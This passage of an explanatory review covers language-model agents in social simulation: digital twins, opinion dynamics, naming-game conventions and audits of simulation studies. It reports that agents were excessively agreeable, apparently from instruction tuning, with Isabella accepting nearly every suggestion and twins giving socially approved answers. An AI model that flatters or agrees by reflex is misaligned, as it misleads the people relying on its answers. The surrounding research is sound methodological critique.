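In the removal tests, all the versions answered questions about the same two days, which the full design had produced. The tests therefore show that reflection and planning improve an agent's account of itself, but not whether the party would have happened without them.

Park and colleagues judged their agents only by how believable they were. They compare the agents to Disney characters, and their aim was close to that of Reynolds, whose simulated flock only had to look right to an audience. A believable agent may still not behave like a real person, because real people often do things that a viewer would find out of character.

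Some of the agents' mistakes matter for social simulation. Yuriko said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *The Wealth of Nations*, a detail that came from the language model's training rather than her simulated life. Agents walked into shops after closing time and into an occupied bathroom because nobody had described those norms to them in words. They were also much too agreeable. When other agents suggested a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event for the party, Isabella rarely refused, and she eventually told people that she loved literature. Park and colleagues suspect that this agreeableness came from *instruction tuning*, the training that makes a chatbot helpful and polite. Agents like this would adopt almost any idea in a simulation of how ideas spread.

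### A thousand real interviewees

To test whether an agent is accurate, rather than just believable, researchers need to compare it with a real person. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life story and views. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

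Each person's agent is a language model that receives the interview transcript and an instruction to answer as that person would. The original agents used GPT-4o. In a 2026 revision of the study, Park and colleagues rebuilt them with Claude Opus 5.5 and compared them with agents given other information. They removed 27 GSS questions that overlapped with the interview, which left 150.

| Source of the predicted answer | Share of GSS answers that match |
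|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Agent with demographic details | 60.4% |
| Agent with a paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Agent with the person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Agent with the interview | 69.4% |
| Agent with both the interview and the survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

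The first version of the study became known for a figure of 85%. As Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) explain in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, this was the agents' accuracy divided by people's consistency with themselves. The division reasonably allows for people who change their answers, but it produces flattering scores. Giving everybody the most common answer would score 75%, compared with 87% for the interview agents in the table. It is more informative to measure how much of the gap between that simple guess and people's own consistency the agents close. They close half of it with the interview alone and two-thirds with both sources.

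This improves on demographic details, which add almost nothing to the simple guess. Some of the gain comes from looking things up, since the interviews contain the answer to about one question in ten. For about four in ten, they contain information the model can reason from. A full-time student, for instance, probably has no supervisor at work. The interview agents were accordingly better on facts and behaviour, where they matched 80% of answers, than on political attitudes, where they matched 67%. Accuracy fell only to 67.1% when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript.

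The agents did no better than simpler methods at predicting choices in economic games, such as how much money to share with a stranger or trust one with. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents with both sources missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Agents with only demographic details missed by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everybody missed by 0.28. When people played again two weeks later, their own choices differed by 0.21. This may be the study's most important result for agent-based models, which are mostly about what people *do* when the outcome depends on others.

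The researchers designed the study and collected the data before three of them founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of this kind. A fourth owns shares in it.

### Digital twins and new questions

Peng and colleagues ran a broader and less favourable test of *digital twins*, meaning language-model agents that imitate particular people. They started from an existing dataset of about 2,000 Americans who each answered over 500 questions on their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. An earlier test with the same dataset had reported 72% accuracy, or 88% of people's consistency with their own answers. But it did not compare the twins with agents that had only demographic details, and it relied on well-known experiments that might have been in the language model's training data.

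Peng and colleagues therefore invited the same people to 19 further studies, many of them new, which measured 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article or accept an algorithm that screens job applicants. GPT-4.1 received all of a person's earlier answers and predicted the new ones. The accuracy of a prediction is 1 minus the error divided by the range of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, a prediction of 6 scores 0.83 if the person answered 5.

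| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation between twins and people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Information about the person hardly improved the twins' accuracy, but it did improve the correlation, which measures whether the twins of people with high answers also give high answers. Correlation can improve without accuracy improving. For example, if two people answer 3 and 5 and both of their twins answer 4, each twin is off by one point. If the twins instead answer 2 and 4, each is also off by one point, but their answers are in the right order. A correlation of 0.20 is still weak. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

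*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires. Low average error often meant that the model had predicted a typical person, and only a few combinations of model and trait produced predictions more specific to the individual.

The interviews probably helped so much more partly because most GSS questions concern work, family, religion and politics, which people also discuss in a two-hour account of their lives. Peng and colleagues asked about things, such as hiring algorithms, that the earlier answers hardly touched. Their accuracy measure also leaves little room for improvement, since random answers already score 0.63. The two studies are therefore compatible, since a twin can be fairly good on subjects close to what the person has already said and little better than a generic agent on others. This is a problem for modellers,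 who mostly want to simulate situations that people have not yet faced.

Another approach is to train the language model on human behaviour. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a model trained on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' models did. But when Peng and colleagues used Centaur as the basis for their twins, it did worse than GPT. They suggest this may be because Centaur is built on an older model, or because of the format of their questions.

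Park and colleagues had more success when they trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same questions it would be tested on. Its accuracy on the GSS rose from 69.0% to 75.2%. An ordinary statistical method, also trained on other participants' answers, reached 72.6%, about the same as Claude Opus 5.5 without such training. The language model's main advantage over the statistical method is that it can attempt questions nobody has yet answered.

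### Too typical, too agreeable, too rational

Errors that differ at random from agent to agent might cancel out in a large simulation, but many of the errors in these studies are in the same direction, including several that Park and colleagues measured.

| Measure | Agents with demographic details | Agents with interview and survey | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
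| Average correlation between pairs of answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

*Too little variety* appears in the first row. Peng and colleagues found it too. Their twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

The next two rows are a form of *stereotyping*. Simulated conservatives hold fewer views that don't fit the type than real conservatives, who usually hold a few. The Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly and were especially unreliable for Republicans and Black adults. Its companion page, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between groups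 and made some answers nearly universal. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) tested 18 language models on policy questions and also found weaknesses in subgroup analysis, which people often cite as a strength of simulated respondents.

Agents represent people more accurately when given more information about them. Agents given only a person's demographic details agreed more often with an agent given no information about that person (75%) than with the person (61%). Agents given the interview and survey answers agreed more often with the person (73%) than with the agent given no information (64%). The gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups also shrank from 7.9 to 5.2 percentage points, the same as the gap in how consistent people's own answers were.

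Smallville's politeness has a counterpart among the twins. They thought people fairer and more trustworthy than the real participants did, and were more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. Their answers were also less closely related to people's where one answer was more socially acceptable. (They were friendly to technology too, and minded targeted advertising less.)

The twins were also too well informed and too rational. They tended to know the correct answer to factual questions, and often failed to show the biases that psychologists find in people. In tests by Peng and colleagues, the twins showed a bias toward default options in a classic experiment but not in a new one. This looks like data leakage, meaning that the model had seen the classic experiment in its training data. Detailed information did not correct the twins' excessive rationality in the economic games either.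 Critics used to complain that economists' agents were too rational to be human, and agents built on language models have the same problem for a different reason.

### What newer models have improved

Park and colleagues compared two generations of language model on the same people. Agents using Claude Opus 5.5 matched 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points more of the participants' General Social Survey answers than agents using GPT-4o, whatever information they had. Claude Opus 5.5 did not make significantly better use of the personal information, since agents with demographic details gained almost as much as those with the interview and survey. Results on the economic games did not improve consistently.

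Some distortions got worse. The spread of the agents' answers fell from 94% to 70% of the spread among people when the agents had only demographic details, and from 93% to 84% when they had the interview. With the interview, the typical exaggeration of experimental effects also grew from 3.3 times to 5.2 times.

Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report that newer models and more data didn't help in their four experiments. Their publisher, Verasight, sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in that result, just as Simile has a commercial interest in the opposite result.

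Greater accuracy and less variety may have the same cause. When Park and colleagues repeated a question, GPT-4o's answers varied more than the newer model's, and after they corrected for this, the two models were equally accurate on the GSS. The newer model's advantage may therefore come mainly from its consistency. Suppose 70% of people with a certain background support the death penalty, and nothing in their interviews distinguishes supporters from opponents. An agent that always answers yes is right 70% of the time, but a group of such agents contains no opponents. If each agent instead answers yes with a probability of 70%, the group has the right mix, but each agent is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

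A researcher who wants to predict individuals should prefer the steady agent, but in an agent-based model the missing variety can change the outcome. In Granovetter's crowd of 100 people, whose thresholds follow a bell curve, everyone riots when the standard deviation is 13. If language-model agents narrowed this spread as much as the best-informed Opus agents narrowed the spread of survey answers, the standard deviation would be 11.3, and the riot would stop at about two people.

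## Opinions that converge or split

Language-model agents vary too little, a particular problem for simulations of opinion, which are meant to explain why people keep disagreeing. Conversation tends to make people more alike, so Robert Axelrod, the defender of simple agents, asked in 1997 why all differences don't eventually disappear. In 1964, Robert Abelson had found that nearly all the mathematical models he knew ended in universal agreement, but studies of real communities often found two opposed camps. He wondered "what on earth one must assume" to produce them.

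### Averaging

These models treat an opinion as a number, such as the right speed limit for a motorway. In each round, everyone adopts a weighted average of the group's opinions:

xᵢ(t + 1) = aᵢ₁x₁(t) + aᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t)

where aᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j, and each person's weights add up to 1.

An average can't fall outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so nobody ever becomes more extreme than the most extreme person at the start. If everyone gives at least 10% of their weight to the same newspaper editor, that part of the average is the same for everybody, so the range of opinions shrinks by at least 10% each round. After 22 rounds, less than a tenth of the original range is left.

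Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, give a weaker condition that is still enough for consensus: any two people give some weight to at least one person in common. Lasting disagreement requires something like two subgroups that ignore each other completely.

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added stubbornness by having people keep some weight on their initial opinions. In one of their examples, four people start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and finish at 60, 60, 75 and 75. Without stubbornness, the same weights would bring all four to 75, because the third person listens to nobody else. Stubbornness therefore preserves some disagreement, but it can't explain how a group moves further apart. In this example, the gap between the extremes still falls from 60 points to 15.

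### Listening only to similar people

Hegselmann and Krause studied a rule called *bounded confidence*. Each person's new opinion is the unweighted average of their current opinion and all others within a distance ε of it. Everyone updates at the same time.

Even among six people with opinions evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the outcome depends heavily on ε, the largest gap between two opinions at which people still take each other into account. When ε is 0.2, the person at 0 averages 0 and 0.2 and moves to 0.1, while the person at 0.4 averages 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and stays at 0.4.

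| Round | Opinions when ε = 0.2 | Opinions when ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80, 1 | 0, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80, 1 |
| 1 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.15, 0.23, 0.40, 0.60, 0.77, 0.85 | 0.375, 0.44, 0.50, 0.50, 0.56, 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.19, 0.26, 0.41, 0.59, 0.74, 0.81 | all at 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.23, 0.29, 0.42, 0.58, 0.71, 0.77 | |
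| 5 | 0.31, 0.31, 0.38, 0.62, 0.69, 0.69 | |
| 6 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | |

With ε at 0.4, the group agrees after three rounds. With ε at 0.2, it splits because its extremists become more moderate. The two people in the middle move closer together at first, but by round 4 the person who started at 0 has reached 0.23, which is within 0.2 of the person at 0.42. The person at 0.42 now listens to two people on the left and only one on the right, and moves back to 0.38. The same happens on the other side. The gap in the middle widens to 0.24, and the two halves never listen to each other again.

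Hegselmann and Krause simulated 625 people with random starting opinions. At ε = 0.01, 38 different opinions survived. At 0.15, people ended up in two camps, and at 0.25 they all agreed. Fifty repetitions at each of 40 values of ε showed the same progression from many opinions to two and then to one. The values of ε at which these changes happen depend on the number of people and how their opinions are spread. The six people in the table, for example, would still split at 0.3.

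People may also differ in how widely they listen. In *Models of Social Influence*, a review of the field, Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017) simulated 100 people, including five extremists at each end who listened to hardly anyone else, while the moderates listened widely. In some runs almost the whole population finished at one extreme, although the two sides had started with equal numbers. This can happen when the moderates gather in the centre and then drift, by chance, out of reach of one group of extremists while the other group can still pull them.

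### Axelrod's villages

Axelrod traced his interest in social influence to a school assignment he had at fourteen. His town was considering training police officers and firefighters in each other's work, so he called the fire station to ask what people there thought. The man who answered said, "I don't know much about it, but we're all against it down here."

In the model that Axelrod (1997) reprinted in *The Complexity of Cooperation*, contact depends on likeness. A hundred villages sit on a 10 by 10 grid. Each has a culture made up of five features, such as language or style of dress, and each feature has ten possible traits, so a culture is a string of five digits. The program repeats two steps:

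1. It picks a village and one of its neighbours at random.
2. With a probability equal to the share of features on which they already agree, the village copies one trait on which they differ.

One village in Axelrod's example has the culture 82330 and its southern neighbour has 67730. They share the last two digits, so they have a 40% chance of interacting. If the village copies its neighbour's first digit, it becomes 62330 and the chance rises to 60%. Each copied digit makes further interaction between the two more likely, but neighbours with no digits in common can't interact. The simulation stops changing when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different.

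In 100 runs, the median number of separate cultures at the end was three. Fourteen runs ended with one culture and ten with more than six. Raising the number of traits per feature from ten to 15 increased the average number of surviving cultures from about 3 to 20. Adding features had the opposite effect, because neighbours with more features are more likely to match on at least one and so begin to interact. With 15 traits and ten features, the average was 1.4.

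Large territories also ended with fewer cultures than medium-sized ones, which surprised Axelrod so much that he suspected a programming error. An independent team rebuilt the model and confirmed the result. Large grids take longer to settle, which gives boundaries more time to dissolve. But in the only relevant data he could find, on languages in the Solomon Islands, larger islands had more languages, with about one more for every extra 190 square miles above a certain size. Axelrod suggested that this was because languages drift apart on large islands and the environment varies more there. His model includes neither effect.

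### A little random change

A reviewer asked Axelrod to add *cultural drift*, in which villages occasionally change a trait at random. He tried, but found the results too complicated to explain. Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues later showed in *Global culture* that when random changes are rare, diversity no longer lasts and the whole grid ends up with one culture.

Two neighbouring regions with nothing in common are stable only until something disturbs them. If a village on the border randomly adopts a trait from the other side, the two sides can interact, and more copying may follow. The new trait often dies out, but each random change gives the border another chance to dissolve, whereas a completely uniform grid has no borders.

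Frequent random changes preserve diversity, because new differences appear faster than copying can remove them. Klemm and colleagues estimate that a grid of N villages needs about N × ln(N) steps to absorb one change. For 100 villages that is roughly 500 steps, so a single culture emerges only if changes are much rarer than one in 500 steps. In very large populations even rare changes keep the grid diverse. They also found that, once there is random change, the results are much the same without the assumption that made Axelrod's model original, that villages copy neighbours according to likeness.

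Andreas Flache and Michael Macy replied in *Local Convergence and Global Diversity* (2011). In their version, a village responds to the combined influence of its neighbours instead of copying one at a time, so an isolated odd trait is much less likely to spread, and diversity survives random change far better. They conclude that cultures may stay different because each discourages its members from experimenting.

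### Do people behave like this?

Neither bounded confidence nor Axelrod's rule can push anyone beyond the range of opinions that existed at the start. To produce two camps that move further apart, some modellers assume repulsion. In one version, a person who meets someone at a distance d changes their opinion by

μ(1 − 2d) × (the other person's opinion − their own)

which is a pull when d is below one half and a push when it is above. With μ at 0.5, someone at 0.3 who meets someone at 0.7 moves to 0.34. Someone at 0.2 who meets someone at 0.8 moves away, to 0.14. Repeated meetings drive the population to the two ends of the scale.

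If people recoil from distant views, keeping hostile groups apart reduces polarisation. In another kind of model, people exchange arguments and become more polarised when they hear only their own side, so keeping groups apart makes polarisation worse. Anyone deciding whether a social media feed should show opposing posts would need to know which kind of model is closer to the truth.

Flache and colleagues complain that modellers have used bounded confidence or Axelrod's model in hundreds of papers but rarely explain why they chose one over the other, and almost never check whether the other would change their conclusions. The reviewers knew of no research that had measured how far apart two people's opinions must be before they stop influencing each other, or before they start to drive each other's opinions further apart. Modellers have therefore been guessing ε, although its value determines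 whether a simulated group reaches consensus or splits.

The experimental evidence is better for attraction than for repulsion. Many experiments have shown people moving towards the views of those around them. Psychologists have also found that people like similar others more and are more open to their influence, and research on social networks supports this. Some experiments from the 1950s suggested that people move away from sources they dislike or disagree with, but critics found weaknesses in the methods of many such studies. In 2016, Károly Takács and colleagues tried to avoid these weaknesses and found that neither dislike nor disagreement consistently pushed people away. Flache and colleagues think repulsion may still occur when emotions are strong or the groups are hostile. This seems reasonable, but modellers have little evidence for assuming repulsion in every conversation between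 people who disagree.

Bounded confidence also fails to match some experiments. Discussion groups sometimes agree on a position more extreme than any member held beforehand, which no kind of averaging can produce.

### Language models that drift towards the facts

Language-model agents seem to avoid these guesses, because they can read an argument and respond to it without a formula. Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, using groups of ten GPT-3.5 agents. Each agent had a persona with a name, age, occupation and political leaning, and a starting opinion from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly in favour), with two agents at each of the five levels. In each of 100 steps, the program picked two agents at random. One wrote a tweet, the other read it and reacted, and a second language model turned the reaction into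 a number.

The 15 topics were questions with known answers, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy or whether the sky is blue on a sunny day. Chuang and colleagues ran each topic once with a true claim and once with a false one. They also told agents to use only information from the simulation. Without that restriction, about 15% of responses included invented material, such as conversations with imaginary friends.

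Some groups received an extra instruction, in either a weak or a strong version. The weak version told agents that they were more likely to believe information that supported their beliefs. The strong version told them to believe only such information and dismiss everything else. At the start, opinions averaged 0, with a standard deviation of 1.49.

| Instruction | False claim: final average | False claim: standard deviation | True claim: final average | True claim: standard deviation |
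|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.33 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Weak confirmation bias | −0.96 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Strong confirmation bias | −0.90 | 1.24 | −0.10 | 1.52 |

Without an instruction, the agents largely gave up their assigned opinions and moved towards the facts. They rejected false claims more firmly than they accepted true ones, perhaps because developers train chatbots to correct falsehoods. Results were similar with the models GPT-4 and Vicuna, and with groups of 20 agents.

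Two further tests show that much of this movement was not social influence. In one, agents gave their opinion ten times without ever interacting, and they still tended to drift towards the facts. In the other, all ten agents began by strongly agreeing that global warming is a hoax, and they finished at an average of −1.3. In an averaging or bounded-confidence model, a unanimous group never changes its opinion, because each agent hears only the opinion it already holds. The agents in this test must have got their new opinion from the language model.

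Chuang and colleagues say that the instructions reproduced earlier models' finding that confirmation bias splits a population into more varied opinions. The effect is in that direction, but the strong instruction nearly guarantees it. With true claims, the standard deviation barely changed, from 1.49 to 1.52. Agents that dismiss all contrary information have little reason to change their opinions, just as people in Hegselmann and Krause's model keep theirs when ε is close to zero.

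### Newer models and hidden anchors

Studies with newer models disagree about whether agents stay within the range of their starting opinions. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that a 2026 study by He and colleagues found that agents in conversation behaved largely like Friedkin and Johnsen's stubborn people. But the study's program kept each agent's initial opinion available throughout, which is Friedkin and Johnsen's main assumption. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026), which uses small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, describes a similar procedure. Before an agent writes a post, the program repeats the prompt that gave the agent its opinion, then shows the agent up to ten posts from its neighbours. Any stubbornness in such a simulation comes at least partly from this repetition.

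*Hidden Anchors* reports that the stubborn-people model fits only some families of language model. It estimates an "anchor" for each agent, an opinion that keeps pulling the agent back. In some families the anchor is the agent's starting opinion, and the group's opinions stay within their original range. In others the anchor lies elsewhere, and support for the correct answer moves outside that range.

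This could produce Chuang and colleagues' result. Suppose all ten agents start at +2, and each new opinion is 90% the group's average and 10% an anchor at −1.3. The group's average falls to about −0.1 after ten rounds and −0.9 after twenty, and it ends at −1.3 although no agent ever argued for that view.

Language-model agents may also reproduce the other half of Axelrod's mechanism, in which likeness leads to contact. James He, Wallis and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour*, studied an online society of 33,299 chatbots. Communities formed around bots that used the same language and, among the English-speaking ones, around bots that posted similar content. This doesn't show that contact then made the bots more alike. (The lead researcher works for a company called Artificial Societies.)

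These simulations still need an assumption about how agents influence each other. In the older models, that assumption is an equation, and a modeller can vary ε in 40 small steps to find where consensus gives way to division. With language models, part of the assumption is in the prompt, and nobody knows what value of ε corresponds to "more likely to believe". The rest is in the training, which the modeller usually can't change and which may pull agents towards an opinion that none of them started with.

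One partial remedy is to give the agents explicit rules as well. *Hidden Anchors* describes OpinioNet, a 2026 system that combines language-model agents with explicit rules for the effects of outside events, the social network and people's reluctance to change. It matched real changes of opinion on social media better than three classical models, including bounded confidence. Researchers who leave influence to the language model can at least repeat Chuang and colleagues' test with agents that never interact. The older models don't need this test, because their agents change their opinions only when they interact.

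## Shared conventions among language-model agents

When language-model agents discuss whether global warming is a hoax, they may drift towards the facts in their training data. *Conventions*, such as calling junk email "spam", look like a fairer test of whether agents can reach agreement by influencing one another, because any word will do as long as everyone uses the same one. Language-model agents do form conventions in experiments, but critics say they may simply have recognised the experiment.

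### The naming game

Luc Steels devised the naming game to test the idea that a language can organise itself without a designer. *Detection of communities with Naming Game-based methods* describes a simpler version that Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues proposed in 2006. Each agent keeps a list of names for the same object, and all the lists start empty. A round goes like this:

1. The program picks a speaker and a hearer.
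2. The speaker says a name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
3. If the name is new to the hearer, the hearer adds it to its list.
4. If the hearer already has the name, both agents delete all their other names.

Here is a short run with four agents.

| Round | Speaker and hearer | Name | Ada's list | Ben's list | Cleo's list | Dan's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada to Ben | blip | blip | blip | | |
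| 2 | Cleo to Dan | zorp | blip | blip | zorp | zorp |
| 3 | Ben to Cleo | blip | blip | blip | zorp, blip | zorp |
| 4 | Ada to Cleo | blip | blip | blip | blip | zorp |
| 5 | Cleo to Dan | blip | blip | blip | blip | zorp, blip |
| 6 | Dan to Ben | blip | blip | blip | blip | blip |

After round 2, a speaker picked at random is equally likely to say either name. After round 4, three of the four possible speakers would say "blip". A name that more agents hold is spoken more often, and each match deletes competing names, so its lead grows. This amplifying feedback loop is path dependent. If Dan had spoken to Cleo in round 4, she would have dropped "blip" and the two names would have been tied again.

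### How people do it

Earlier experiments on human conventions often used pairs or small groups. Baronchelli's review *The emergence of consensus* describes one in which two people had to meet in one of several rooms on a screen. They could communicate only through a trackpad that prevented writing, and they invented their own signs.

In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) recruited groups of 24, 48 and 96 people online. In each round, two people saw the same picture of a face and each typed a name for it without seeing the other's choice. Both earned $0.50 if the names matched and lost $0.25 if they didn't. They then saw each other's answer and moved on to another partner. Participants didn't know how large their group was and earned nothing for agreement across it.

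When any player could meet any other, every group settled on a single name. In the groups of 24, over 60% of the players used the winning name by round 12, and all of them did by rounds 20 to 22. The group of 96 took about as long. In a survey afterwards, every respondent from these groups knew the winning name, but none knew how many people were using it.

In other groups, arranged in a ring or a random network, each person met only the same four neighbours. These groups never agreed on a single name. Some rings started faster, and half of all attempts matched as early as round 4, but different names then became entrenched in different parts of the network. After 25 rounds the success rate was no higher than 75%, and on average only a third of people used the most popular name. In the fully mixed groups, frequent early failures prevented local names from becoming entrenched.

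### Letters in place of names

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli replaced the people with language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, and every agent in a group ran on the same model. The standard group had 24 agents, which chose from ten letters of the alphabet. Agents earned 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch.

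Each prompt described a two-player game and listed the agent's last five rounds, without mentioning a group. The program shuffled the order of the letters every time so that a preference for the first one listed could not decide the outcome.

All four models produced conventions, three of them by round 15. Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, at a similar speed, and so did groups that chose from all 26 letters. The agents seem to have agreed slightly faster than the human groups, but most of the human groups could invent names and proposed more names than they had members.

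### A bias that appears after two failures

Some letters won far more often than others, even though all were equally good. This was partly because individual agents preferred "A" from the start, so it always won when it was available.

The researchers then offered the agents only Q and M. Agents with an empty memory showed no significant preference between them in any of the four models, yet the groups favoured M. To find out why, the researchers measured what a Llama 3.1 agent does after each possible pair of opening rounds. The table rearranges their figures.

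| First two rounds | Plays M if its last partner played M | Plays Q if its last partner played Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch, then mismatch | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Mismatch, then match | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Match, then mismatch | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Match, then match | 99.9% | 98.9% |

An agent with no preference would have the same figure in both columns. The top row shows the large difference and accounts for nearly four-fifths of the bias. After two failures, agents usually follow a partner to M but often refuse to follow one to Q. Overall, 56.3% of agents choose M in the third round. Other agents then encounter M more often, which strengthens its lead.

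Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a "collective bias" and conclude that developers should test models in groups as well as individually. The conclusion is sensible, but the name is slightly misleading, because a tester could find the same preference in a single agent by giving it a history with two failures. The group creates such histories and then amplifies the preference.

### How many rebels does it take?

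The researchers also tried to overturn conventions. They started with a group in full agreement and introduced a committed minority of agents that always played the other letter. In theoretical models, the minority needed to overturn a convention ranges from 10% to 40% of the group, and a 2018 experiment with people supported a figure of 25%.

Among the language models, the share of rebels needed to replace a convention ranged from 2% for Llama 3, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67% for Llama 2, which is a majority. Replacing Q with M took fewer rebels than replacing M with Q, and Llama 3.1 groups that had agreed on Q switched to M without any rebels.

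Like people, these agents have a tipping point, but its position depends so heavily on the model and the letter that it is not a reliable basis for estimating how many activists could change a human custom.

### Did the agents recognise the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, gave 14 language models the description of the game, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most models identified a coordination game and said that the best move after a match is to repeat it. They were less reliable at predicting that everyone would converge, though many did. An agent that coordinates as people do would make the same choices as one that reproduces what it has read about coordination games, so the results don't show which kind of agent produced them.

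They also object that the program trims an agent's list of names after a match, as in the original game, so the agent repeats the matched name almost automatically.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defend the trimming as a standard part of the game. They say the thing to explain is how pairs that have settled on different names come to agree. They asked the models whether the game involved one opponent or a population, and every answer was one opponent. With one opponent, the best plan is to keep the first name that works. But if everyone did that, different pairs would keep different names and the group would never agree.

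In the published choice rates, a Llama 3.1 agent repeated its letter 99.4% of the time after one match and switched 97.3% of the time after one mismatch. With only two letters, both responses copy the partner's last choice. If agents always did this, two agents who mismatched would swap letters, and the number of agents playing each letter would never change. The agents' consensus on one letter must therefore come from how they respond to longer histories, and the textbook advice to repeat a success does not explain it.

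The reply also cites the committed minorities, because agents reproducing a remembered outcome should have kept the established letter. The favoured letters also varied between models, which would be odd if all the models were reproducing the same literature.

So the agreement seems to arise from interaction, but this doesn't show where each agent's way of choosing came from. Flint Ashery and colleagues can leave that question open because they say they are studying groups of AI agents, not treating them as stand-ins for people. Anyone who wants to use such agents to learn about human conventions needs an answer. Flint Ashery and colleagues suspect that leakage could spoil tests with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers another a share of some money. In their informal trials in early 2024, most models' responses cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices.

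People can also know too much about an experiment. Barrie and Törnberg cite a finding that economics students are more likely than others to reach equilibrium in coordination games. But in Mohan and Biro's *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads* (2026), pairs of people with more information took longer to form a convention in a colour-matching game first used with baboons.

### A check of 576 simulations

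*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) extends this concern to the whole field. The September 2026 revision applies six tests, whose initials make up the name, to 576 studies from 350 papers. The percentages exclude studies that reported too little to be judged.

| Test | What a study has to do | Studies that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Give agents different backgrounds or traits | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Let agents respond to what other agents really did | 92.6% |
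| Memory | Let agents keep information from round to round | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Avoid instructions that push agents towards the result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Keep models from working out the study's aim | 37.7% |
| Realism | Compare the results with evidence about real people | 36.1% |

At least 91.1% of the studies failed one or more tests, and only 14 passed all six. For the unawareness test, the reviewers gave each study's instructions to six recent models and asked them to infer the study's aim. The models were right 65.2% of the time. Older models were right 50.8% of the time in a pilot with 39 papers. The reviewers take this as a sign that the problem grows as models improve, which is likely, but the pilot used a different set of papers.

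The figure for steering is less certain. The same six models classified 50.6% of the prompts as pushing agents towards the expected result, but the share ranged from 27% to 72% across individual models. The models also tended to count ordinary personality descriptions as steering, which human experts did not.

The reviewers then reran five published simulations after removing the features they objected to.

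| Simulated effect | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in fake news | No instruction to show confirmation bias | Believers fell from 56% to 33% |
| Friendships following "the enemy of my enemy is my friend" | Agents talked, and received no list of who liked whom | Balanced groups of three fell from 61% to 34% |
| A message passed along a chain of 15 agents | No instruction to be as accurate as possible | The message changed faster |
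| Following the majority | A discussion replaced a count of who chose what | Agents changed their answers less often |
| Popular agents attracting more friends | Agents talked, and did not see how many friends others had | No significant change |

The reviewers' claim that such effects often "vanish or reverse" is too strong for the fake news, which a third of agents still believed. The last effect also survived. Some reruns changed more than the agents' awareness. People, too, might follow a majority less if they had to work out its size from a conversation.

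The friendship study is more informative because the reviewers made the changes step by step. Letting agents talk had hardly any effect. The share of balanced groups was 14 percentage points lower once the agents had varied profiles, and 26 percentage points lower once the instructions no longer revealed the theory.

### Separating emergence from recall

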